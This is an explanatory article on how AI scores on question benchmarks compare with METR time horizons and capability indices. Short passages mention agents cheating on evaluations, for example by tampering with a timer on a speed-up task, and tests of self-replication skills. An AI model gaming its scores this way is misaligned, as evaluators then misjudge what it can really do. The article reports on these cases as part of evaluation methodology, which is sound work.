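# How AI performance on autonomous and research-engineering tasks compares with scores on question-answering benchmarks

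## What is being compared: questions, indices and autonomous tasks

Researchers measure the abilities of large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, in two main ways. They can ask a model short questions with known answers and count the correct replies. Or they can give it a task, such as fixing a bug or speeding up a program, along with the tools to do it, and score the result. The two methods gave very different impressions of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

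OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) places GPT-4 near the 88th percentile of human candidates on the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, and near the 99th on the verbal part of the GRE, a test for graduate schools. GPT-4 also correctly answered 86.4% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 academic and professional subjects, on which the best earlier language model had scored about 71%. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, later ran GPT-4 on practical software tasks and timed skilled people on most of the same tasks. METR measures a task's length by the time a person needs to complete it, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), rounds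 GPT-4's time horizon to about four minutes. METR's first estimate was 5.4 minutes, which fell to 3.5, with an interval from 1.6 to 6.9, on TH1.1, the larger task suite that METR (2026) introduced in January 2026.

OpenAI's most quoted result, that GPT-4 placed in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, overstated how well the model did relative to human candidates. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, published in April 2024 and covered by Tech Brew (2024), found that the figure fits percentile charts from February sittings in Illinois, when most candidates are retaking the exam after failing it in July. Compared with first-time candidates, GPT-4 scored at about the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays. Compared with those who passed, it scored at about the 48th percentile overall according to the abstract, or the 45th according to the results section, and the 15th on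 the essays.

OpenAI's table also includes some poor programming results, which matter here because METR's tasks are mostly about software. GPT-4 solved 3 of 45 hard problems from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises, and ranked below the 5th percentile on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. These tests asked only for short, self-contained solutions, so some of the gap between GPT-4's exam results and its four-minute result on METR's tasks comes from the subject rather than from the need to work autonomously.

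Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) reviewed 31 failed runs by a later version of GPT-4 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the METR paper that introduced the time horizon. In 12 runs the model kept repeating an action that had already failed, and in 8 it gave up too early. Faulty reasoning or mental arithmetic accounted for 6. An exam gives a model little opportunity to make either of the two most common mistakes.

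The exact number of minutes is less certain than it looks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Within that range, a slight change in ability changes the horizon a lot. The contrast still holds, since even half an hour is short compared with a professional's project, but no conclusion should depend on whether GPT-4's true horizon was three minutes or nine.

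### Questions with known answers

A question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of short questions with known answers. The model answers each question in one response, without taking any other action. To test GPT-4 on MMLU, OpenAI showed it five solved examples, then a question with four options, and asked for the letter of the correct option. Marking only requires comparing letters with an answer key, so it costs almost nothing.

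GPQA, which Rein and colleagues published in 2024, is also multiple-choice but much harder. Specialists wrote its 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry so that a web search gives little help. An invented question in its style would name a starting compound, list three reagents added in sequence, and ask how many distinct carbon signals the final product gives in an NMR spectrum, with four numbers to choose from. A layman could look up each reagent but would still have to work out how the molecule changes through all three steps.

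A test's human baseline is the recorded score or time of skilled people on the same material. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises two such baselines for GPQA. People with or working towards a doctorate in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% excluding errors that they recognised in retrospect. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, with unrestricted web access and over half an hour per question on average. GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both expert checkers got right and most non-experts got wrong, where guessing gives 25%. So although GPT-4 was near expert level on many of the exams that existed in 2023, specialists could still write questions that it mostly failed.

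By 2026 MMLU was saturated, meaning that the best models scored too high for the test to separate them. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 later scored 86.4%, GPT-4o reached 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. Lee points out that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can hardly score above 93%, and differences between models scoring from 88% to 93% may be noise. When a test saturates, researchers write a harder one, but scores on the two tests are not directly comparable, so the record of progress has to start again. One way around this problem is a benchmark index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single number per model. The research organisation Epoch AI produces one called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best-known indices now include agent tests as well as questions, which complicates any comparison between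 an index and agent results.

Chat preference rankings, which news reports often print beside benchmark scores, measure which model's replies people prefer. On LMArena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, two unnamed models reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply. The site ranks the models from these votes. OpenAI ran a smaller, private comparison of this kind for GPT-4. On 5,214 user prompts, human judges who did not know which model had written which reply preferred GPT-4's to that of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, in 70.2% of cases. These comparisons have no answer key or maximum score, so models cannot reach a ceiling as they did on MMLU. The rankings also don't show how far the leading model is from a human expert, because no experts are included.

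### Work that a model does alone

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools so that it can take many actions towards a goal. The software that supplies the tools and manages the loop is called the scaffold. The scaffold gives the model the task, and the model replies with an action, such as a command to run or a file to open. The scaffold carries out the action and returns the output, which the model uses to choose its next action. The loop ends when the model submits its work or reaches a limit on time or on the amount of text.

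One of METR's tasks is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, which takes a person about nine minutes. An agent has to find the relevant files, guess the fault, make a change, check whether it helped, and drop its first guess if it was wrong. Another task is to write custom GPU code that makes a program for testing trading strategies thirty times faster, which takes a person about eight hours. A program scores the outcome of both tasks. METR makes around six attempts per task, and people then check suspicious runs for cases where the agent got its score by a trick.

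Autonomous tasks and question answering overlap somewhat, since METR's shortest tasks are questions or nearly so. One is to pick the shell script from four file names, which takes people three seconds. Of the 170 tasks in the original suite, 66 were single steps of 30 seconds or less. METR added them to measure models from before 2023, which could do little else, so the earliest time-horizon estimates rest largely on tasks that have little to do with autonomy.

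An agent's score also depends on both the model and the scaffold. When METR moved from its own testing software to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-4o's estimated horizon on identical tasks fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. Estimates for most other models changed proportionally less, and the confidence intervals are wide, but GPT-4o's drop in average score was statistically significant.

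Human baselines are harder to get for tasks than for questions. For the original suite, Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 attempts by skilled professionals, totaling 2,529 hours, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, objects that this ignores the people who failed, and calculates that counting them would raise the models' horizons by 28–47% but hardly change how fast horizons grow. The choice of people matters even more. On a small set of tasks from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The choice of comparison group also affects exam results. GPT-4's bar exam score was at the 90th percentile or the 48th, depending on which test-takers it was compared with.

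There are three kinds of agent tests. Time-horizon suites such as METR's include tasks of very different lengths to find the length at which a model begins to fail. Research-engineering tests compare models with human experts on practical machine learning tasks. RE-Bench, for example, has seven tasks and allows a person eight hours for each. Replication tests such as RepliBench check the separate skills an AI system would need to obtain resources and run copies of itself without human help.

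These tests saturate too, but the effect appears as a less precise estimate. When a model solves nearly everything in a time-horizon suite, too few failures remain to locate its limit, so the uncertainty interval widens. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for that winter called the enlarged suite nearly saturated, and by May METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's November 2026 update as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Its suite adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to the summary in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

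### Why safety researchers want both

Many AI companies have committed to applying stricter safeguards once measurements show that a model has certain capabilities. Kwa and colleagues name the autonomous development of weapons of mass destruction and self-replication outside human control as examples of what a sufficiently capable system might do. Both involve long sequences of actions. A model that can only describe how to rent a server would get the same mark in a quiz as one that can also rent it, pay for it and keep it running. (Helping a person to build a weapon is different, because a good answer may itself be the danger.) Yet for most of the period since 2020, the widely reported scores measured how well models answered questions.

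The comparison also matters because testing models on autonomous tasks takes time and money. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate one model. It pays its human testers $50 an hour or more, so Lee estimates that a single human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. If question-answering scores predicted agent results well, evaluators could use them as a cheap early warning and save the expensive tests for models that needed them. But relying on those scores would falsely reassure evaluators if agents can improve quickly while the scores stay flat.

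### What it means to lag

In 2025 METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) described models that beat experts on most exam-style problems and could not reliably do the work of a remote assistant. It is natural to say that autonomy lagged behind. But the word has at least three meanings, and they can come apart. Agents may be at a lower level against humans on the same date. They may reach the same level at a later date. Or they may improve at a slower rate. Here is an invented case, in which human experts pass 90% of the items on both tests:

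| End of year | Questions the best model passes | Tasks the best model passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 60% | 10% |
| 2023 | 80% | 20% |
| 2024 | 88% | 35% |
| 2025 | 90% | 60% |
| 2026 | 90% | 85% |

Whether agents lagged at the end of 2026 depends on whether one compares levels, dates or growth. Task scores were only five points below question scores, but models had reached 60% on the tasks three years after they reached 60% on the questions. Task scores grew faster during 2026, rising 25 points while question scores did not change. In 2023 they had grown more slowly, by 10 points compared with 20 for question scores.

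Growth is hard to compare because question scores in the table stop at 90%, which may only mean that the test had nothing left to measure. Part of any apparent catching-up by agents can come from this saturation of the question benchmarks. Levels are also hard to compare, since a time horizon of four minutes has no equivalent in percentages of correct answers, and the two can be related only through how people do on each. Kwa and colleagues warn that this human comparison is often skewed, because the makers of some benchmarks deliberately kept the items that current models got wrong, which makes the models look worse beside humans than they would on an ordinary sample.

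Scores on two tests can correlate strongly even when their levels are far apart. Suppose that five models finish in the same order on a set of questions and on a set of tasks. The rank correlation, which measures how far two tests put models in the same order, is then 1, the highest possible value, even if the best model passes 90% of the questions and only 10% of the tasks. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 both on MMLU (86.4% against 70.0%) and on METR's tasks (about four minutes against about 30 seconds), but it was still far from doing a programmer's job. Scores can also correlate poorly when the abilities being tested are closely connected. Among models that all score from 88% to 93% on MMLU, the order may be little more than chance, and if so, their MMLU scores would correlate poorly with any agent test.

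## How an index and a time horizon are calculated

Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon both come from fitting an S-shaped curve to a table of results, with a model's expected success depending on how far its ability exceeds the difficulty of the test. They differ mainly in that Epoch AI infers each benchmark's difficulty from models' scores on it, whereas METR times people doing each task. METR can therefore state a model's ability in minutes, which Epoch AI cannot, but it can only use tasks whose length it knows. Epoch AI can combine dozens of otherwise unrelated benchmarks, provided that some of the same models have scores on them.

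### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the ECI. They give every model one number, its capability, and every benchmark two numbers, a difficulty and a slope. The formula is:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep, and a small increase in capability takes a model from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them.

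Suppose a hypothetical benchmark has a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability of 150 is 5 points above the difficulty, so its expected score is σ(0.2 × 5) = σ(1), or about 73%. A model at 140 would score 27%, one at 160 would score 95%, and one at 170 would score 99%. The same 10-point gain in capability therefore adds 46 percentage points between 140 and 150 but only 4 between 160 and 170, where the benchmark is nearly saturated.

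A program estimates the capabilities and difficulties from the scores. It starts with the same capability for every model and the same difficulty for every benchmark, then adjusts these numbers until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had no score. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The program does not use release dates or the amount of computing power used to train each model, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

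Models with scores on both an older and a newer benchmark connect the two. Epoch AI's published data for three mathematics tests show how this works. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, scored 54% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and has no score on the other two tests. GPT-5 has no GSM8K score, but at its high reasoning setting it scored 91% on a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 27% on FrontierMath, which is much harder. These two models have no test in common, but other models connect the tests. GPT-4o mini scored 91% on GSM8K and 7% on the mock AIME, and o1-mini scored 47% on the mock AIME and 1% on FrontierMath. With enough of these overlaps, the program can place all three tests and all the models on one scale, where Mistral 7B scores 112 and GPT-5 about 150.

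The connection is weakest for the hardest benchmarks. When a benchmark is so new that every model does badly on it, all the scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and many estimates of its difficulty would fit them. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard the newest benchmarks are.

The scores determine only how far apart models and benchmarks are relative to one another. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty, or doubling them all and halving the slopes, would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, much as the Celsius scale was set using the freezing and boiling points of water. Because zero is arbitrary on this scale, a model at 150 is not 15% better than one at 130.

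According to Epoch AI, a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but this is hard to check. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay from August 2026, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units as a thermometer does, so the same step on a chart could represent a large improvement in one place and a small one in another. If so, any claim that an index is speeding up or slowing down depends partly on the choice of scale.

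Small differences in ECI mean little. In Epoch AI's mathematics data, GPT-5 has an ECI of 150.00 at its medium reasoning setting and 149.63 at its high setting, although it did better on both the mock AIME and FrontierMath at the high setting. Changing the settings can also make a larger difference, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has an ECI of 138 without extended reasoning and 142.5 with it. Because Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever new scores arrive, a model's ECI can also shift slightly without new tests of that model.

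The formula's biggest simplification is that it gives each model only one capability. Ho and colleagues looked for cases where this assumption fails. On SWE-Bench Verified, where models fix bugs in real software projects, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Two models with the same ECI can therefore perform quite differently as agents.

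### What the indices contain now

Most of the benchmarks that Ho and colleagues name are question-answering tests, including older ones that the best models have saturated, such as MMLU, GSM8K and WinoGrande, and harder ones such as GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath. Others, like GeoBench, test how well models understand images. SWE-Bench Verified is an agent test. The ECI must include at least one other software test, since Epoch AI calculates a separate ECI for software engineering from some of the general index's benchmarks and requires results on at least two of them.

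The influence of agent tests on the ECI can change, because its benchmarks have no fixed weights. A benchmark affects a model's ECI most when the model's score is on the steep part of the curve. A leading model in 2026 would score close to the maximum on GSM8K whether its capability were 150 or 160, so its GSM8K score would be almost no help in telling the two apart. Its ECI therefore depends mostly on the tests it has not yet mastered. If a growing share of those are agent tests, the ECI of leading models will depend more on agent work, even if the list of benchmarks stays the same.

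The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from a company that tests AI models, is simpler. It is a weighted average of scores. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in the current version, 5.0.1:

| Test | What the model does | Weight | Agent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Produces reports and other files for business projects | 15% | Yes |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes the code of open-source projects | 15% | Yes |
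| Terminal-Bench-Science | Carries out scientific research tasks in a terminal | 15% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Does software and system administration work in a terminal | 10% | Yes |
| AutomationBench-AA | Completes office workflows across simulated apps | 5% | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience | Answers factual questions, losing credit for wrong guesses | 15% | No |
| HLE-Diamond | Answers difficult academic questions | 10% | No |
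| CritPt v2 | Solves research-level physics problems | 10% | No |
| GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long documents | 5% | No |

The five agent tests make up 60% of the index, so it mostly reflects performance on agent tasks rather than question answering. These tests are also long compared with earlier agent tests. A model can take up to 500 turns on an AA-Briefcase task and 1,000 steps on a Terminal-Bench-Science task.

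Artificial Analysis converts Elo ratings to a score from 0 to 1, while Epoch AI leaves out Elo-style rankings and accepts only benchmarks already scored on that scale. Elo ratings, which are also used for chess players, have no maximum. For AA-Briefcase, the rating is based on judges' comparisons of pairs of submissions and on pass or fail checks. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1, so a model rated 1,000 gets a quarter of the available credit.

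A weighted average also cannot connect old tests to new ones. Artificial Analysis replaces tests as models master them, so a score of 50 on one version of its index does not mean the same as a score of 50 on another. It now publishes a separate Progress Index for comparing models released years apart. Like the ECI, the Progress Index uses item response theory, a family of statistical methods.

METR's time horizons almost certainly do not enter the ECI, because they are in minutes and Epoch AI accepts only scores from 0 to 1. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* page also presents them as a separate measure, with figures taken directly from METR. Ho and colleagues used the horizons as an outside check on their capability scores and found that the two fit fairly well. That check would have made little sense if the horizons had already gone into the scores. Some agreement between the ECI and METR's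 horizons is still expected, since the ECI includes other agent tests that need many of the same skills as METR's tasks.

An index that mixes question-answering and agent tests cannot show by itself whether question-answering scores track autonomy. Suppose a model scores 80% on questions and 30% on agent tests, and its successor scores 80% and 60%. With 40% of the weight on questions and 60% on agent tests, the index rises from 50 to 68 along with the agent results, although the question scores have not changed. Even if question scores and agent scores were uncorrelated across models and varied by the same amount, this index would have a correlation of 0.83 with the agent scores inside it (0.6 divided by the square root of 0.6² + 0.4²).

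To avoid this, a researcher has to remove the agent tests from the index or compare agent results with individual question benchmarks. Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics and software engineering help only partly. A researcher can use them to identify models that are unusually good at one of these subjects. For example, a model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 is better at mathematics than expected from its overall level. But Epoch AI scales both indices to the same overall level as the general one, so a researcher can't use them to tell whether models as a whole are much worse at software than at mathematics.

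### How METR calculates a time horizon

The TH1.1 suite has 228 tasks: 66 very short ones, 157 from HCAST (a collection of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks), and 5 of RE-Bench's research-engineering tasks. METR gives human testers generally the same instructions and tools as the agents and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful human attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. In a post about the method's limits (METR, 2026), a main contributor to the time-horizon paper estimates that ordinary averages would have made the human times about 25% longer.

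According to Fithian, METR had no usable times from human testers for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. The testers also don't know the projects they are working on, so METR suggests reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or an outside contractor two hours.

To test a new model, METR first tries it on a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold and fix technical faults. It then runs the model six times on each task in a separate test set and scores each run as a pass or a fail. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag runs in which the agent may have cheated, for example by tampering with the timer when told to make a program faster. Several people review the flagged runs and change the scores where necessary. METR also checks that the token limit was high enough for the model to finish its work.

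METR then fits this curve to the results for each model:

chance of success = σ(slope × (log horizon − log task length))

This formula has the same form as the ECI's, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of the task's length in place of difficulty. Because of the logarithms, doubling a task's length always reduces a given model's odds of success by the same factor, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the expression in brackets is zero and the chance of success is 50%. METR gives less weight to tasks that closely resemble one another, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts about as much as four unrelated ones.

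METR originally estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, as *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported soon after the model's release. A 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1, and an 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1, so making a task shorter by a factor of 5.48, from 137 minutes to 25, multiplies the odds of success by 4. The slope of the curve is therefore log 4 divided by log 5.48, or about 0.81. An eight-hour task is 3.5 times as long as the 50% horizon, which divides the odds by 3.5 to the power of 0.81, or about 2.8. The curve therefore implies that GPT-5 has odds of about 1 to 2.8, or a chance of about 26%, of completing an eight-hour task.

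On the same curve, GPT-5 would succeed at about 98% of one-minute tasks and 17% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its success rate declines gradually as tasks get longer, with no sharp drop at 2 hours 17 minutes. The horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. When agents succeed, they usually finish much faster than people.

A 50% chance of success could mean that a model passes every task half the time or that it always passes half the tasks. GPT-5 falls between the two. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian, who wrote the re-analysis with Drew Nguyen, found the same pattern across models. In 83% of model-task pairs, every run had the same result, compared with about 60% if runs were independent. Running a model six times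 on one task therefore provides much less information than running it once on each of six tasks, so METR cannot make up for a shortage of tasks with more runs.

The curve does not explain how models fail. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both METR's curve and one in which success decays exponentially with human working time to results on a set of mathematical programming puzzles. The two curves ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave similar horizons. The paper treats horizons as summaries of one benchmark, and they depend on which people and tasks are chosen. METR's follow-up work supports this, since horizons for mathematics were fairly close to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter.

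### How firm the horizon is

In its post on the limits of the method, METR warns readers to take seriously the intervals around its estimates, which have usually extended from about half the estimate to double it, and further for recent models. The largest source of uncertainty is the choice of tasks. When METR replaced its original suite with TH1.1, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed.

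Long tasks are the scarcest in the suite, and none is longer than 30 hours. METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but it has human times for only 5 of the 31 and estimates for the rest. A horizon of 12 hours or more therefore depends mostly on tasks that nobody has timed. METR has since moved to TH2, which Kinniment and colleagues describe, but nearly all published comparisons between horizons and indices use the older suites.

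The tasks are also tidier than ordinary work. METR rates them on 16 features that make work messy. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the average task has 3.2 of these features and none has more than 8. Every task has a clear aim and automatic scoring.

#### Errors in the human times

One HCAST contributor also doubts the measured times. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that METR let testers drop tasks on which they were making no progress, and that most had to stop after eight hours. Both rules increase the number of failed attempts that METR leaves out of its averages.

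The individual times vary widely too. METR (2026) estimated that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the experts' estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest measurements in a noisy set are likely to be too long, so this noise tends to inflate the horizons of the best models. Ignoring failed attempts biases horizons in the opposite direction. METR's rough correction for this noise lowers the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, but the right correction could be anywhere from nothing to 60%.

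In November 2026 ErnestScribbler estimated how much such errors affect the horizons and their growth. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by about as much as one tester typically differs from another, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Doubling times, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is to be expected, because if every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. An error that affects only long tasks would distort the growth rate more. ErnestScribbler could not test one such possibility, that METR gave harder tasks to stronger testers, but thinks it could change the doubling time.

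METR applies the same 50% success threshold to tasks of every length, but people also fail more often on long tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* instead looks for the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. Horizons defined this way grow several times faster than METR's. They also depend heavily on why people gave up, and METR says the reasons were often unrelated to the task.

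#### Errors in the curve

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its calculation. Its software had penalized steep slopes, a common way to stop a curve from following noise too closely, which made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

According to the same post, METR's curve assumes that a strong model almost never fails a very easy task, but models occasionally do. Fitting those few failures flattens the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR tested this by counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as passed by Claude Opus 4.6. Although this improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by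 up to 35%, which mostly stays within METR's published intervals.

The 80% horizon is less certain than the 50% one. METR calculates both from the same two fitted numbers for each AI model, so better results on long tasks can even reduce the 80% horizon. Analysts disagree about whether the published 80% figures are too short or too long. METR's alternative curves often give longer horizons, up to double, whereas *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, which uses a more elaborate statistical model, concludes that the published figures are about ten times too long. The 50% horizon is therefore safer to compare with question-answering scores.

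Fithian and Nguyen tested METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a curve that can bend to fit the data, and used the same spline for all the models. On tasks they had held out of the fit, their versions predicted success better than the standard curve on all 12 of their measures. The spline is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is flat. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

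The two statisticians do not dispute the overall exponential trend. When they plot each model's estimated ability without converting it into minutes, the points, once rescaled, fall almost exactly on METR's published horizons. METR's figures may therefore work better as a general score for ability at software tasks, like an index, than as literal lengths of time.

### Training for the test

In December 2025 a widely read post, *How to game the METR plot*, raised a different objection, that a company could lengthen its models' horizons by training them on exercises similar to METR's tasks. During 2025 the best models had horizons of one to four hours, and METR's original suite had only 14 tasks of that length, so passing one or two more could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. Short descriptions of the HCAST tasks are public, and many of those in this range are cybersecurity contests or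 machine learning exercises. A company might lengthen its models' horizons this way by accident, since AI companies want their models to be good at such work anyway.

A few tasks can noticeably change a model's estimated time horizon. METR estimated a horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though the model passed about 60% of the tasks that take people between one and two hours. The suite had only six tasks of between two and four hours, mostly cybersecurity contests, and the model failed all of them. The post suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training it on hacking. If so, a safety decision made the model look less capable of autonomous work in general.

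The post also argued that the exponential trend was partly a product of METR's curve, since the total share of tasks passed was enough to reproduce it. A METR employee, commenting in a personal capacity, replied that other curves give the same trend, which arises because the tasks are spread fairly evenly over the logarithm of their length and the share that models pass rises at a steady rate. The post's author largely accepted this. Another reply, in the discussion of *How to game the METR plot*, was that the case for exponential growth rests on six years of earlier models and on similar trends in other sets of tasks, rather than on 14 tasks.

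These replies answer the objection for the long-run trend, but not for any one model's horizon, or for the worry that companies train on the kinds of tasks METR uses. METR later compared horizons with and without the tasks whose full text is public, about 15% of TH1.1. For most models, the 50% horizon changed by 5% to 10%. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because it had done so well on the RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. This makes copying unlikely but does not rule out training on similar tasks. METR acknowledged in its January post that this is hard to avoid, because AI companies can use almost any task with automatic scoring for training.

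A commenter on the post also noticed that the choice of units changes how large the differences between models look. On METR's tasks, o3 scored about 66% overall, GPT-5 about 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 about 75%. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, however, was roughly twice GPT-5's and three times o3's. Neither measure is wrong, but results on question-answering benchmarks nearly always appear as percentages. A chart that sets MMLU scores beside time horizons would therefore make agents appear to improve much faster, even if the underlying gains were the same.

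## Theory: why small gains in accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes

Question scores and time horizons can also diverge, whatever units are used, because long tasks have many steps. If a single mistake ruins the result, a model has to get every step right. A model that is nearly perfect on single questions may then fail at most long tasks, and a slight further improvement may let it finish them.

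### How errors compound

Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, that errors on different steps are independent, and that it never repairs a mistake. Its chance of completing n steps is then p multiplied by itself n times, or pⁿ. Setting pⁿ equal to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives the length at which it succeeds half the time:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Length completed half the time | Chance of completing 100 steps |
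|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 0.003% |
| 95% | 14 steps | 0.6% |
| 99% | 69 steps | 37% |
| 99.5% | 138 steps | 61% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 90% |

If a task requires every step to succeed and errors are independent, improving accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% raises a model's chance of completing 100 steps from about 37% to about 90%. Going from 90% to 95% is a larger gain in accuracy, but the chance stays below 1%. When errors are rare, the task length a model completes half the time is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles that length.

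*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. If a model starts at 80% accuracy and halves its error rate every year, its score rises by 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, while the length of task it can complete roughly doubles each year, from 3 steps to 7, 14 and 27. The same arithmetic also supports a more pessimistic view. AI researcher Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

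However, a benchmark score only roughly approximates p. A GPQA question may require more reasoning or more specialised knowledge than a typical step of an agent's work. Question benchmarks are also least precise near 100% accuracy, where small differences matter most. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the difference between 99% and 99.9% accuracy is about two wrong answers, and the faulty questions in MMLU make such differences undetectable. The formula explains how agents could improve quickly while question scores barely change, but it cannot convert an MMLU score into a time horizon.

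### A half-life for agents

Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same idea to METR's data, measuring task length in minutes of human working time instead of steps. In this model an agent has a constant hazard rate: its chance of failing in the next minute of the task is the same however far it has got. Its success rate therefore falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

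Under the model, the 50% horizon should be ln(0.5)/ln(0.8), or about 3.1, times the 80% horizon. METR estimated horizons of 59 and 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of 3.9, which Ord considered within the margin of error. But METR's original estimates for GPT-5, 137 and 25 minutes, give a ratio of 5.5, and the ratio for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 10.

Measurement error explains part of this, because noise in the human times and occasional failures on very easy tasks widen the gap between the two horizons. When METR roughly corrected the Claude Opus 4.6 figures for noise in the human times, the ratio fell to between 5 and 6, depending on the curve, which is still well above 3.1. METR also found that a single slope shared by all models predicted results on unseen families of tasks better than a separate slope for each model, so much of the difference between models' ratios may be noise.

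Hamilton (2026) tested the constant hazard rate by fitting a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

chance of success = exp(−(task length / λ)^k)

Here λ sets the length of task a model can manage, and k determines how the hazard changes during a task. A k of 1 means a constant hazard, and a lower k means failure becomes less likely the further the agent gets. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. On this curve the ratio of the two horizons is 3.1 to the power of 1/k, so GPT-5's ratio of 5.5 implies a k of about 0.67, which is within Hamilton's range for leading models.

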